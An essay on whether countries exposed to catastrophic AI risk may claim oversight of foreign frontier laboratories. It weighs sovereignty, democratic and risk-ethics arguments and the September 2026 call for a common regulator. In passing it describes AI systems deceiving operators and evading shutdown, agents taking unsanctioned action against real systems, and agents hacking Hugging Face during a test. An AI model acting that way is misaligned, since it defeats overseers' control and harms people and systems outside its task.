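# Objections to treating shared catastrophic AI exposure as grounds for foreign oversight

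## What exposed states ask for, and the five objections

Whether one country may supervise dangerous work in another is an old question in law and ethics, and it now applies to artificial intelligence. A serious failure at an AI laboratory in California or Beijing could kill people in Nairobi or Oslo, whose governments can neither stop the work nor inspect it. Some researchers and campaigners, and more cautiously some governments, conclude that this exposure gives those countries grounds to oversee the laboratory (the exposure claim). Critics answer that being at risk creates no such right, or that exercising it would leave everyone less safe.

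Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that a company keeps for its own use, because a model can escape, leak or be used by its owner without ever being sold. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets one at 10^26 computing operations in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both build general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold on estimated computing power. Host states are the countries where frontier developers work, today mainly the United States and China. Two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's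 first global AI science panel* (2026).

An exposed state is one that would suffer from a catastrophe but has no authority over the developer. Host states are also exposed states, since the United States is exposed to Chinese laboratories and China to American ones. A middle power is a state with substantial economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, Germany, Japan or Korea. Schwab and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include states such as Kenya and Nigeria. Most exposed states lack such weight, so they are not middle powers under the narrower definition.

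A catastrophe could cross a border by three routes, which the computer scientist Bengio (2025) treats as new categories of risk in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*. The first is misuse, such as a terrorist group engineering a new pathogen with a model's help and starting a pandemic. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it, deceives its operators and evades their attempts to shut it down. The third is concentration of power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy under itself. Testing for accidents would not detect this risk, because the AI might work exactly as its owner intends.

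### The argument in five steps

Proponents seldom separate the danger from the right that they derive from it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI development carries a risk of catastrophe.
2. The risk falls on people outside the host state.
3. Those outsiders have not consented to the risk and cannot protect themselves from it.
4. Whoever bears such a risk has a right to oversee its source.
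5. So exposed states may oversee foreign frontier AI.

Premise 1 requires only a real chance of catastrophe, even if catastrophe is unlikely. In July, the United Nations (2026) published a preliminary report from its scientific panel on AI, whose members warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed nineteen events that same month, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. None of these events was a catastrophe, but they are evidence that developers and testers do not fully control the systems they run. This supports premise 1 but does not establish it.

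Few people who accept premise 1 dispute premise 2, since pandemics and computer worms cross borders. The part of premise 3 about consent is easy to establish, because nobody asked the outsiders. The part about self-protection is harder to judge, and an episode from June 2026 bears on it. Anthropic, an American developer, had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, then its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It later lifted the restriction. Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the episode shows how dependent foreign governments are, and that they fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while bearing the brunt of its harms. A government that hopes to defend its networks with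 the best available model must also rely on the host state for access to that model.

Premise 4 is the moral premise, and the argument depends mostly on it. The closest a proponent comes to stating it is in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) from a Canadian institute for international governance. They complain that a small, unrepresentative group of people in rich countries decides which AI systems to build. They argue that these decisions plausibly impose severe risks on people everywhere, and so call for processes that "appropriately represent the interests of all affected parties". This is weaker than premise 4, because a process can represent a country's interests without giving the country any right of oversight, much as a court can protect a child who has no vote in its decisions.

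### Five degrees of oversight

Much also depends on what "oversee" means, since it can refer to anything from a monthly bulletin to the power to shut down a company. It helps to distinguish five levels of oversight, from least to most intrusive.

At the lowest degree of oversight, the exposed state *receives information*. This would typically include a developer's safety protocol and the results of its tests before release.

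A state is *notified of dangers* when the host or the developer promptly warns it about a particular event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. With notification, the host state would tell other governments about such a break-out while they could still act on it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from several continents signed that September, requests shared reporting of serious safety incidents, among other things.

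*Consultation* also lets the exposed state object before the developer trains or releases a model, though the host still decides. The September signatories came close to this when they proposed an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". One such threshold might be the ability to carry out AI research without human help.

*Inspection* lets outsiders from the exposed state or an international agency check for themselves. Cass-Beggs and colleagues draft a duty that would require states to cooperate fully with verification, including the monitoring of AI facilities under their control.

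A *veto* lets outsiders stop the work. The same draft would bar states from allowing any AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety unless the international community authorises it. It sorts systems into four tiers: those with negligible risk would need no common rules, those with manageable risk would need a licence that meets global standards, riskier ones could be built only inside a joint international laboratory, and the riskiest could not be built until adequate safety measures existed. The veto is collective, so Kenya or Norway could not exercise it alone.

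These distinctions matter because an objection may rule out a veto without ruling out notification. If foreign inspectors would steal secrets, for example, that is a reason to keep them out of the building but not to withhold notice that a model has escaped. Someone who accepts the exposure argument therefore still has to say which degree of oversight it supports, and a critic has to say which degree the criticism applies to.

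### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) is an early, mild call for exposed states to have a say in how AI is governed. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, recommended international agreements on AI modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. It called for diplomacy among the leading AI nations, with "significant contributions" from countries that "unduly bear risks of technology being developed elsewhere", a phrase that implies the exposure is unfair. Their part in the negotiations would amount to consultation, while an intergovernmental body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would provide some inspection.

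By September 2026 the institute's president had turned to what each country can do at home. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, urged every government to license AI companies before development and before release, and to bar any company that fails basic safety requirements from its market. This demand is tougher but needs less justification, because a government that closes its own market uses authority it already has and needs no right to oversee anyone abroad. However, the country is still exposed to a model that causes harm from inside a foreign laboratory.

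Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute asks for more than consultation. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies coordinate AI regulation, share advanced chips among themselves and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan (2026) replied in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the risks Amodei describes do not stop at the coalition's boundaries, and that developing countries with weak cyber defences and overstretched hospitals are among the most exposed. Ryan wants the most exposed states at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, which amounts to a collective veto. Ryan's justification for this shifts slightly. Ryan first says that rules are legitimate when those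 who must *comply* with them have helped shape them, and later says the same of those *exposed* to the danger. Only the later version supports premise 4, because most exposed states have no frontier developer and so would have little to comply with.

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence have gone further and designed a treaty that middle powers could sign without waiting for the United States or China. It is meant to supplement a scheme for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Under that draft, the United States and China would lead. The middle-power treaty covers the case in which they decline, and its purpose is to press them into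 joining. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.

Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from outside. If a country continued forbidden research, they would jointly escalate through agreed steps, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would also recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so in extreme cases a state could claim the right to use force against it in self-defence.

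The case for the treaty starts from the self-interest of middle powers. A middle power cannot win the AI race, and its alternative to the treaty is to ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner keeps control of its AI and respects the middle power's independence. The treaty's advocates claim a right only in the clause on self-defence, where the claim is very strong. They think economic pressure might suffice if the coalition formed early, but acknowledge that a superpower that believed it was a few years from superintelligence might accept even total isolation for a chance to win. They also grant that the United States could pick off members one at a time, and suggest heavy penalties for leaving.

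It is uncertain how many exposed states would describe their own concerns this way. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, records that debates about AI in many middle powers and emerging economies rarely focus on shared catastrophe. Their governments worry about dependence on foreign companies, and when Washington blocked access to Fable, the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch". The workshop took place three months before the September call, and opinion may have changed since. Still, researchers and campaigners have made the exposure claim on behalf of these states more often than the states themselves have.

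Countries can also be exposed to AI in ways that safety inspections can't fix. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the 193 countries with no frontier developer "to tax and regulate" face the biggest risks to their welfare and security, even if the AI built in San Francisco is particularly safe. That may well be true, but it supports a demand for a share of the gains better than a demand to see test results, and the exposure claim concerns only catastrophe.

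### The objections

The sovereignty objection denies premise 4. It holds that a state has final authority over what companies do on its territory, so a foreigner at risk may have a grievance but gains no power to supervise them. The policy analyst Leicht gives a political version in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, seeing no way that the US government would let another country dictate to it on AI. This version concerns whether anyone could act on the conclusion and leaves all four premises unchallenged.

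Other critics offer a counterexample to premise 4. They say that nuclear-armed states have exposed the rest of the world to catastrophe since 1945, yet nobody thinks this gave Ireland or Peru a right to oversee American or Russian arsenals.

The charge of hypocrisy is that middle powers build AI themselves and would not accept from foreigners the oversight they demand. It bears partly on premise 3, since a country that takes part in a risky business looks less like a bystander who never consented. But it mainly blocks the conclusion for these particular states, by holding that they are in no position to press whatever rights exposed states have in general. Critics can add that middle powers have placed few binding requirements on developers at home. Schwab and colleagues found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law across twenty jurisdictions, and they found no binding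 duty outside the European Union for developers to evaluate their models.

According to the security objection, exposed states have a right to oversight, but using it would not help. Inspectors and detailed reports give spies a way to get a developer's secrets, especially a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. A thief who copies the weights has the model, and a stolen model is another source of catastrophe. The objection applies to the inference from premise 4 to the conclusion, which holds only if oversight lowers the risk that justified it, an assumption not stated in the argument's five steps.

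Other critics reject the same assumption because they fear slowing the safer developer. They argue that oversight delays the companies that submit to it and lets a less careful rival take the lead. MIRI reports that people raise this worry against a halt to superintelligence, arguing that a leading country will refuse to stop if a more reckless one can then pass it. The objection applies to foreign oversight in general only if overseers can constrain the careful developer but not the careless one.

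## Whether being affected by a decision gives a right to a say in it

According to premise 4, whoever bears a catastrophic risk has a right to oversee its source. Much of its appeal comes from the broader idea that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect their lives. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, treats this as a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, since people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. Nozick famously attacks the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud.

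### The rejected suitors

Nozick gives several cases in which people are deeply affected by a decision but have no right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, whom she marries, if anyone, matters enormously to all four, yet nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on it. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini thought of retiring, the musicians in his orchestra stood to lose well-paid jobs, but they had no right to help decide whether he retired. Someone who lends out a bus for a year may take it back, even if the borrowers have built their lives around it. In each case the decision already belongs to somebody, who perhaps ought to think about the others but doesn't have to give them a say.

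This counterexample is enough to refute the broad idea, but it doesn't obviously refute premise 4, which is narrower. A rejected suitor never had a right to the marriage he loses, whereas someone who dies in an engineered pandemic did have a right to her life. Before introducing the suitors, Nozick himself sets aside ways of affecting people that violate their rights, such as killing them or chopping off an arm. People don't need a vote on those acts, because nobody may do them.

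Nozick sorts decisions into two groups: those within the decider's rights, in which other people get no say, and those that violate other people's rights, which the decider may not make at all. He doubts that anything important then remains to vote on. But frontier AI fits neither group well. Training a model carries some chance of killing people who had no part in it, which is different from killing them outright and not much like choosing a husband. A defender of sovereignty might insist that the host state has as much right to run this risk as a woman has to choose her husband, but that assumes the risk is the host's to run, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

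### Who would get a vote

Democratic theorists have tried to turn the broad idea into a rule, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. Fung and Gray, in *All-Affected Principle*, write that it is meant to help people whose interests are at stake but who have no way to exert influence through territorial democracy. The standard example is a country that builds a nuclear power station just inside its border.

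Who is affected by a decision can depend on what is decided. Suppose the country holds a referendum on the power station and the voters reject it. The people across the border go on living as before, so the decision has not changed their lives. If only people whose lives the decision changes have a right to vote, they never had one, even though their votes might have been the reason the project failed. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means nearly everyone for nearly every decision. Goodin accepted this result, but a principle that includes nearly everyone does not help draw boundaries.

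Neither reading gives an exposed state a right to a say that exists before a catastrophe and rests on the danger of AI. If only actual effects count, Kenyans gain a right to a say in American AI only after the catastrophe has happened. If possible effects count, they already have that right, but they have the same right over American interest rates and farm subsidies, and the danger of AI adds nothing to their case.

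One way to repair the principle is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes, which Tännsjö discusses in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*. This separates AI from farm subsidies, since an AI catastrophe could cost everyone their lives. But everyone would then have about the same stake in preventing one, so Americans, who are roughly 4 percent of the world's population, would hold roughly 4 percent of the say over laboratories in California. Hardly anyone who makes the exposure claim wants that. The principle also gives rights to people, not governments, so a dictatorship that silences its own citizens would need a further argument to justify overseeing a foreign laboratory in their name.

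Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, raises the more basic doubt that affected people should get to participate at all, even if it were clear who they are. Job candidates care a great deal about whom the selection committee chooses, but they don't get seats on the committee. Employees of a firm bidding for a government contract don't help award it. Miller thinks people can generally demand that decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes this includes a right to put their case in a consultation, and more rarely a right to join in the decision.

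That seems right, but his examples apply to AI less well than they might appear to. A candidate has no place on the committee because the committee is supposed to be impartial and the candidate isn't. An AI developer isn't impartial either, because it stands to profit greatly from the model whose safety it is judging. If partiality disqualifies the exposed state, it should also disqualify the developer, and someone else would have to judge the model's safety.

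Miller has more sympathy for a rival rule, the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to people whom a government binds by its laws and can coerce into obeying them. Such a government shapes people's whole lives by opening some options and closing others, and a vote gives them some protection against domination. Under this principle, it is wrong to deny women the vote, but the neighbours of the power station don't get one. Goodin objected in 2016 that this principle would also extend the vote across the world, because states now outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur and so bind practically everyone. Miller replies that a hypothetical threat of prosecution doesn't shape a life in the relevant sense.

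If only people who are subject to an institution's commands have a right to a say in its decisions, a Norwegian has no such right over a laboratory in California. The laboratory may endanger her, but it doesn't command her to do anything. The hardest case for this principle is the concentration of power. If a state used superintelligence to rule other countries, their people would become its subjects and acquire a right to vote in it, but by then the ruler would have no reason to honour that right. Someone who values the principle because it protects people from domination therefore has a reason to want them protected before they become subjects.

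Neither rule satisfies Miller completely. He points out that, besides who votes, a democracy must settle where a body's decisions apply and which topics it may decide. If a decision affects people across a border, the remedy may be to give that topic to a different body without changing the electorate. He also thinks that a democracy works best when people decide many things together over time, so that nobody is always in the minority, and when they feel enough solidarity to accept defeat. Song's *The boundary problem in democratic theory* likewise argues that the state should bound the electorate, because theorists who extend it beyond the state pay too little attention to the conditions that democracy requires. A world electorate that met only to vote on AI would probably lack those conditions. But Miller allows that states can negotiate legitimate international rules that no voters control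 directly, so his doubts about giving Norwegians a vote in California hardly apply to a treaty.

*Who Should Decide?*, a 2024 chapter, goes further and questions the whole debate over the two principles, criticising theorists for treating democracy as an ultimate value. The criticism has some force here, because people who might die in a catastrophe mainly want to survive, and a competent safety inspector might do more for them than a vote would.

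### When one person may put another at risk

If the complaint is about danger, the question is when anyone may impose a danger on others. Nozick admits that a theory of rights has trouble answering this. Killing someone violates a right, but it is unclear whether imposing a one-in-a-million chance of death does. He considers a threshold of expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) above which an act violates a right. But stealing a penny also violates a right. If a life is valued at ten million dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of ending it is an expected harm of ten dollars, a thousand times the harm of the theft. A threshold low enough to prohibit the theft would therefore forbid most driving.

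That leaves a society three policies for a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the risk-taker pays those he actually harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he endangers. Paying after a catastrophe would not work, because nobody can compensate the dead and no company could afford to compensate the survivors of a pandemic. Paying everyone at risk in advance would be fairer, but Nozick expects that calculating and making all the payments would be enormously expensive.

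Nozick denies that suitors have a right to a say in a woman's choice of husband, but he does let people forbid some risks that others would impose on them. If a manufacturer wants to use a very risky process that might turn out to be harmless, residents near the factory may stop him without compensating him for his lost profit. They would owe compensation only if they took away some ordinary part of life, as when a society forbids an epileptic to drive. A laboratory that has to give up one dangerous training run but can still sell its other models looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic.

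Nozick works out an important limit for countries. Suppose country Y has built a device that might conquer country X, and has started a countdown to using it. Nozick would allow X to attack first in self-defence, even if the chance of disaster were only 2.5 percent. But he would not allow X to attack if Y were only arming, even if the chance that Y would eventually attack were the same. In that case, the harm would still depend on a further wrong decision by Y, whereas with the device Y has nothing more to decide.

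The three routes to an AI catastrophe give different results on this test. Loss of control is closest to the device, since a system that escapes can do damage without a further wrong decision by the developer. Concentration of power is more like arming, because it depends on a later decision to dominate. Misuse by terrorists depends on somebody else's wrong decision. Nozick compares such cases to publishing the plans of bank alarms, and leaves it partly open when others may forbid such acts. This reasoning could give some support to the self-defence clause in the proposed middle-power treaty if a state were about to start a system with a serious chance of escaping, but not if the state were only becoming more capable.

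Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. An exchange of risks can outweigh it. I accept the danger from your car because you accept the danger from mine, and the same kind of exchange can extend across different activities. A large enough benefit to society as a whole isn't sufficient, because then a factory could poison its neighbours whenever everyone else gained enough. Requiring each person to benefit from each risk would be too strict, because then anyone could stop a stranger from driving.

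Such a system might still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

He rejects actual consent as the test because requiring everyone to agree to every risk would give everyone a veto and produce "a society of stalemates". This weakens premise 3 of the exposure claim. Outsiders have not consented to frontier AI, but pedestrians have not consented to other people's driving either, and that alone doesn't make driving wrong.

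Frontier AI has difficulty meeting Hansson's standard. The United States and China expose each other to comparable risks, but Kenya and Norway expose neither of them to anything similar, so they would have to gain in some other way, for instance from new medicines. Suppose a project brings each citizen of the host state benefits worth 100 and each outsider benefits worth 10, and a catastrophe would cost everyone 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, each person's expected loss is 50, which leaves the host's citizens 50 ahead and the outsiders 40 behind. Hansson distrusts expected values for unique disasters, since there is no long run in which the losses even out, but the conflict of interest doesn't depend on the exact figures. On his view, whether outsiders get a fair share of the gains partly determines whether anyone may impose the risk on them, so the complaint about how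 few countries can tax a frontier developer is relevant to safety.

Later philosophers, several of whom Steigleder cites in *Risk and Rights*, have disputed whether a risk wrongs someone who never comes to any harm. John Oberdiek thinks it can, because a risk takes away safe options, much as a hidden trap makes a field less safe to cross even if nobody steps in it. Stephen Perry, whom Steigleder also cites, denies that a risk is in itself a harm. Oberdiek's view is more useful to an exposed state, since a complaint that had to wait for the catastrophe would come too late. But even if Oberdiek is right, it follows only that the developer has a duty not to impose the risk, which leaves open who may check whether the developer fulfils that duty.

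### The neighbour with the explosives

Suppose a woman keeps fifty kilograms of dynamite in her garage, a few metres from the bedroom of the family next door. The family has a claim that she *reduce the risk*, by storing the dynamite properly or getting rid of it. They also have a claim to *justification*, which means she owes them a reason for keeping it there and some evidence that it won't go off. They have a claim to *compensation* if it does go off, and perhaps already if their house has lost value. *Authority to supervise* would be different, because it would let them enter the garage whenever they liked, inspect the boxes and give her orders. People seldom think the family has this authority, even though the family may die if she is careless; they think the family should call the fire inspector.

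There are good reasons to prefer the inspector to the family. The family faces the danger and gets none of the profit, so it would probably order the woman to remove everything, whatever the expense, and it might use its visits to pursue an old, unrelated quarrel. If twelve households live within range of the blast, she would receive twelve sets of orders and in practice would have to follow the strictest. The inspector applies the same rules to everyone, including the family with its gas cylinders. The woman can also appeal against the inspector's decision, and she has a vote for the council that employs the inspector.

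In an emergency, such as smoke coming from the garage, the family may break down the door. If the woman sees the smoke first, she has to warn them, because they can still get out. This is a strong argument for requiring states to notify each other, since a government that learns of an escaped model in time can disconnect hospitals and power stations. But a right to be warned doesn't give the family control over the garage when there is no emergency.

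The claim to justification is stronger than it may look. Nozick discusses a similar claim when he asks what people may demand of someone who wants to punish them. He argues that they have a right to enough information to show that the procedure is reliable and fair, and that they may resist if they don't get it. But they have no right to approve the procedure in advance, because a criminal could then escape every punishment by never approving any procedure. Nozick's subject is trials rather than dangerous technology, but the same reasoning applies. An exposed state could demand evidence that a developer's safety procedures work. It could not forbid the development merely by withholding its approval, because a rival that wanted to cripple the developer would never give it.

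Evidence has to be credible, though. The family can accept the woman's assurances if an inspector has checked them. Without an inspector, they have only her word, and their claim to justification starts to turn into a claim to have someone look inside the garage.

No world inspector exists for frontier AI. John Locke, whom Nozick largely follows, held that where people have no common judge, each of them may enforce the law of nature. Applied to states, this would give every exposed state some authority over every dangerous developer, but it would also bring back the twelve sets of orders. Nozick doubts that any method would settle a dispute between two groups that each think their own procedures reliable and the other's very dangerous. The United States and China could easily become two such groups. Immanuel Kant thought instead that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty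 to set up a common authority, because until they do, each of them is judge in his own case.

Kant's answer seems the better one for the dynamite. If the town had no inspector, it would be sensible for the households to appoint one and open their own garages to inspection as well. The woman could reasonably refuse to let the family supervise her on the ground that an impartial inspector should do it, but not if she also refused to let anyone appoint one. Appointing her business partner would not be enough. He lives in the same house, so he has some reason to be careful, but he shares the profits. A host state's own regulator is in much the same position. It answers to citizens who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but on figures like those above, the gamble may still be worth taking for them.

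Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it gives each exposed state a right to supervise. A more defensible version would give anyone who bears a catastrophic risk a right to have others reduce it, a right to credible evidence that they have done so, and, where no common regulator exists, a right to have the host join in creating one. The first right supports notification, and the second supports receiving information. The powers to inspect and veto would belong to the common regulator, whose rules would also have to bind the states that asked for it.

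## The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI and the American refusal

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a call asking governments to consider creating a common regulator for frontier AI. The United States rejected the idea within two days, first in President Trump's speech to the Assembly and then at a meeting of the Security Council.

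### What the twenty governments asked for

Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries signed the call at its launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, Kazakhstan, Moldova and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted twenty-one countries and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. France stood out because so many of its neighbours had signed, though Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that declining to sign is different from opposing the text. France was in fact about to chair the Security Council meeting, and in November it published its own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

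The text that the President of Finland published contains one request each for companies, governments and UN members. The first is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. A company can't make testing mandatory for itself, so a government would have to, and the text doesn't specify which one. If Congress passed the law and American evaluators ran the tests, the laboratories in California could meet this request without giving any foreigner access. Requiring tests before release also doesn't make the tests themselves safe, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

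The call recommends that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The usefulness of the reports would depend on how quickly they were shared, which the call doesn't mention. A report that arrives six months after a break-out is useful to researchers who count incidents, but a hospital in Nairobi would need it within hours.

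The most ambitious request is for the members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. "Explore" commits nobody to creating anything. "Enable verification" might mean sending inspectors into a data centre or publishing test methods that two countries could use to check on each other. The text also gives states nothing to decide when they meet.

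The call says that AI must stay under human control and that its development must respect international law, and it asks this of everyone, including the signatories. Its definite requests are for information and, on a generous reading, notification of dangers. It mentions consultation and inspection only as things a future institution might do. It does not claim a right to inspect or stop a foreign laboratory, and it does not base its demands on shared exposure to catastrophic risk. If exposed states have a right to have the host state join in creating a common regulator, they could defend stronger demands than these.

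The call is probably mild on purpose, since a stronger text would have drawn fewer signatures. Its mildness also makes it harder to refuse on grounds of sovereignty, because a government that turns it down can't claim to be keeping foreign inspectors out.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its rotating presidency of the Council to call a meeting chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibilities because AI spreads expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can be used for war as well as peace.

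Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). He called for measures that would hardly intrude on a laboratory: a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

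Three company heads also spoke, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each proposed. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments and critical infrastructure operators could warn each other. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had hacked, suggested requiring developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

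Dario Amodei, head of the American laboratory Anthropic, asked the Council for more than Germany and Kenya had two days before. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying states of incidents that matter to global security. His proposal for evaluation and verification systems comes close to inspection, because they would let states assess frontier models and check whether others keep their commitments.

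The call for global cooperation by the CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic undercuts the view of the sovereignty objection as a government shielding its companies from foreign interference, but it doesn't refute the objection. A government answers to its whole public, and the companies have their own motives, since common standards would also bind their competitors. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both firms had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments must help shape them. This doesn't establish a need for foreign oversight, because the American government could meet his demand by regulating OpenAI.

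Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", and he invited allies and partners to share in the benefits. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, was leading China "by a lot" and meant to keep its lead. The remark about China counts against oversight only if oversight would slow the United States more than China. The rest of the American answer combines three independent arguments: that no outside body has authority over American companies, that a global regulator would be captured or slow, and that allies gain more from access to AI than from control over it.

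### Whether an outside body could have authority

The headline of Datoc (2026), *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, states the president's complaint, and the word "globalist" suggests that outside control is illegitimate whatever form it takes. Kratsios had taken the same position at the Council a year earlier. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, summarises that speech as a firm statement that the UN will not "dictate to the United States" on AI.

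The objection is partly right. The UN Charter rests on the equality of sovereign states and forbids the UN to intervene in matters that are essentially domestic. Neither Norway nor the General Assembly can give orders to a company in California.

But a state can also use its sovereignty to accept outside control. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying munitions to Danzig, through the Kiel Canal, although it had agreed in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that its sovereign right to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Russia came first. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against it in 1923, reasoning that a treaty limits what a state may do, but the power to make such treaties is an attribute of sovereignty. Governments have relied on this principle ever since. Under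 the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States freely agreed to let international inspectors visit its private chemical plants because it wanted the same inspectors to visit other countries.

The UN Security Council, which Kratsios was addressing, is an outside body that can already bind the United States on security matters. Its decisions bind every UN member, and the Charter's protection of domestic matters doesn't limit the measures it takes to enforce peace. In 2004 the Council required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists. It could in principle require something similar for AI that helps to make such weapons, and the French argument pointed toward such a requirement. The United States or China could veto that decision. Authority over AI could therefore exist as soon as the United States agreed to it, so the fact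 that it doesn't exist yet is no reason to refuse.

None of this shows that the United States *must* agree. Germany lost because it had already promised to keep the canal open, and the United States has promised nothing about AI laboratories. An argument that it has a duty to agree needs another basis, such as the case of the woman with the dynamite, who couldn't reasonably stop the town from appointing an inspector. The call asked the members of the UN, including the United States, to look into an institution that they would design together, and Kratsios refused that too. It didn't ask him to let Norwegians into a laboratory.

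An American might answer that voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly but not an international official. Treaties leave voters more control than this objection implies. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and a later president can withdraw, as Trump did in 2019 from the treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. Oversight by treaty therefore lasts only as long as the host country wants it, which is a serious weakness for exposed states but also makes such oversight hard to describe as a loss of American sovereignty.

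Leicht's political version of the objection is that Washington would never let another country dictate to it. The arguments above do not refute this as a forecast, and it may well be correct about inspection. But it concerns what exposed states are likely to get, not what they could justly ask for.

### Capture and delay

Someone may accept that the United States could consent and still think that consenting would be foolish. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios warned that dialogue about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The word "drift" suggests that he worries about what a harmless-looking institution might become.

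If an oversight body worked like the General Assembly, each of 193 members would have one vote. Nearly all of them have no frontier developer and would lose little directly from strict rules, so they might favour such rules whatever the expense to others. A rival of the United States could also court their votes. At the Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. China's companies specialise in these, as ABC News notes, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. A global safety standard that favoured open models would therefore benefit China considerably.

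Delay is easier to document than capture. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. In September 2026, two leading American developers each released a new model in the same week. If a global body needed two years to agree on a test, even a good test might apply only to models no longer in use.

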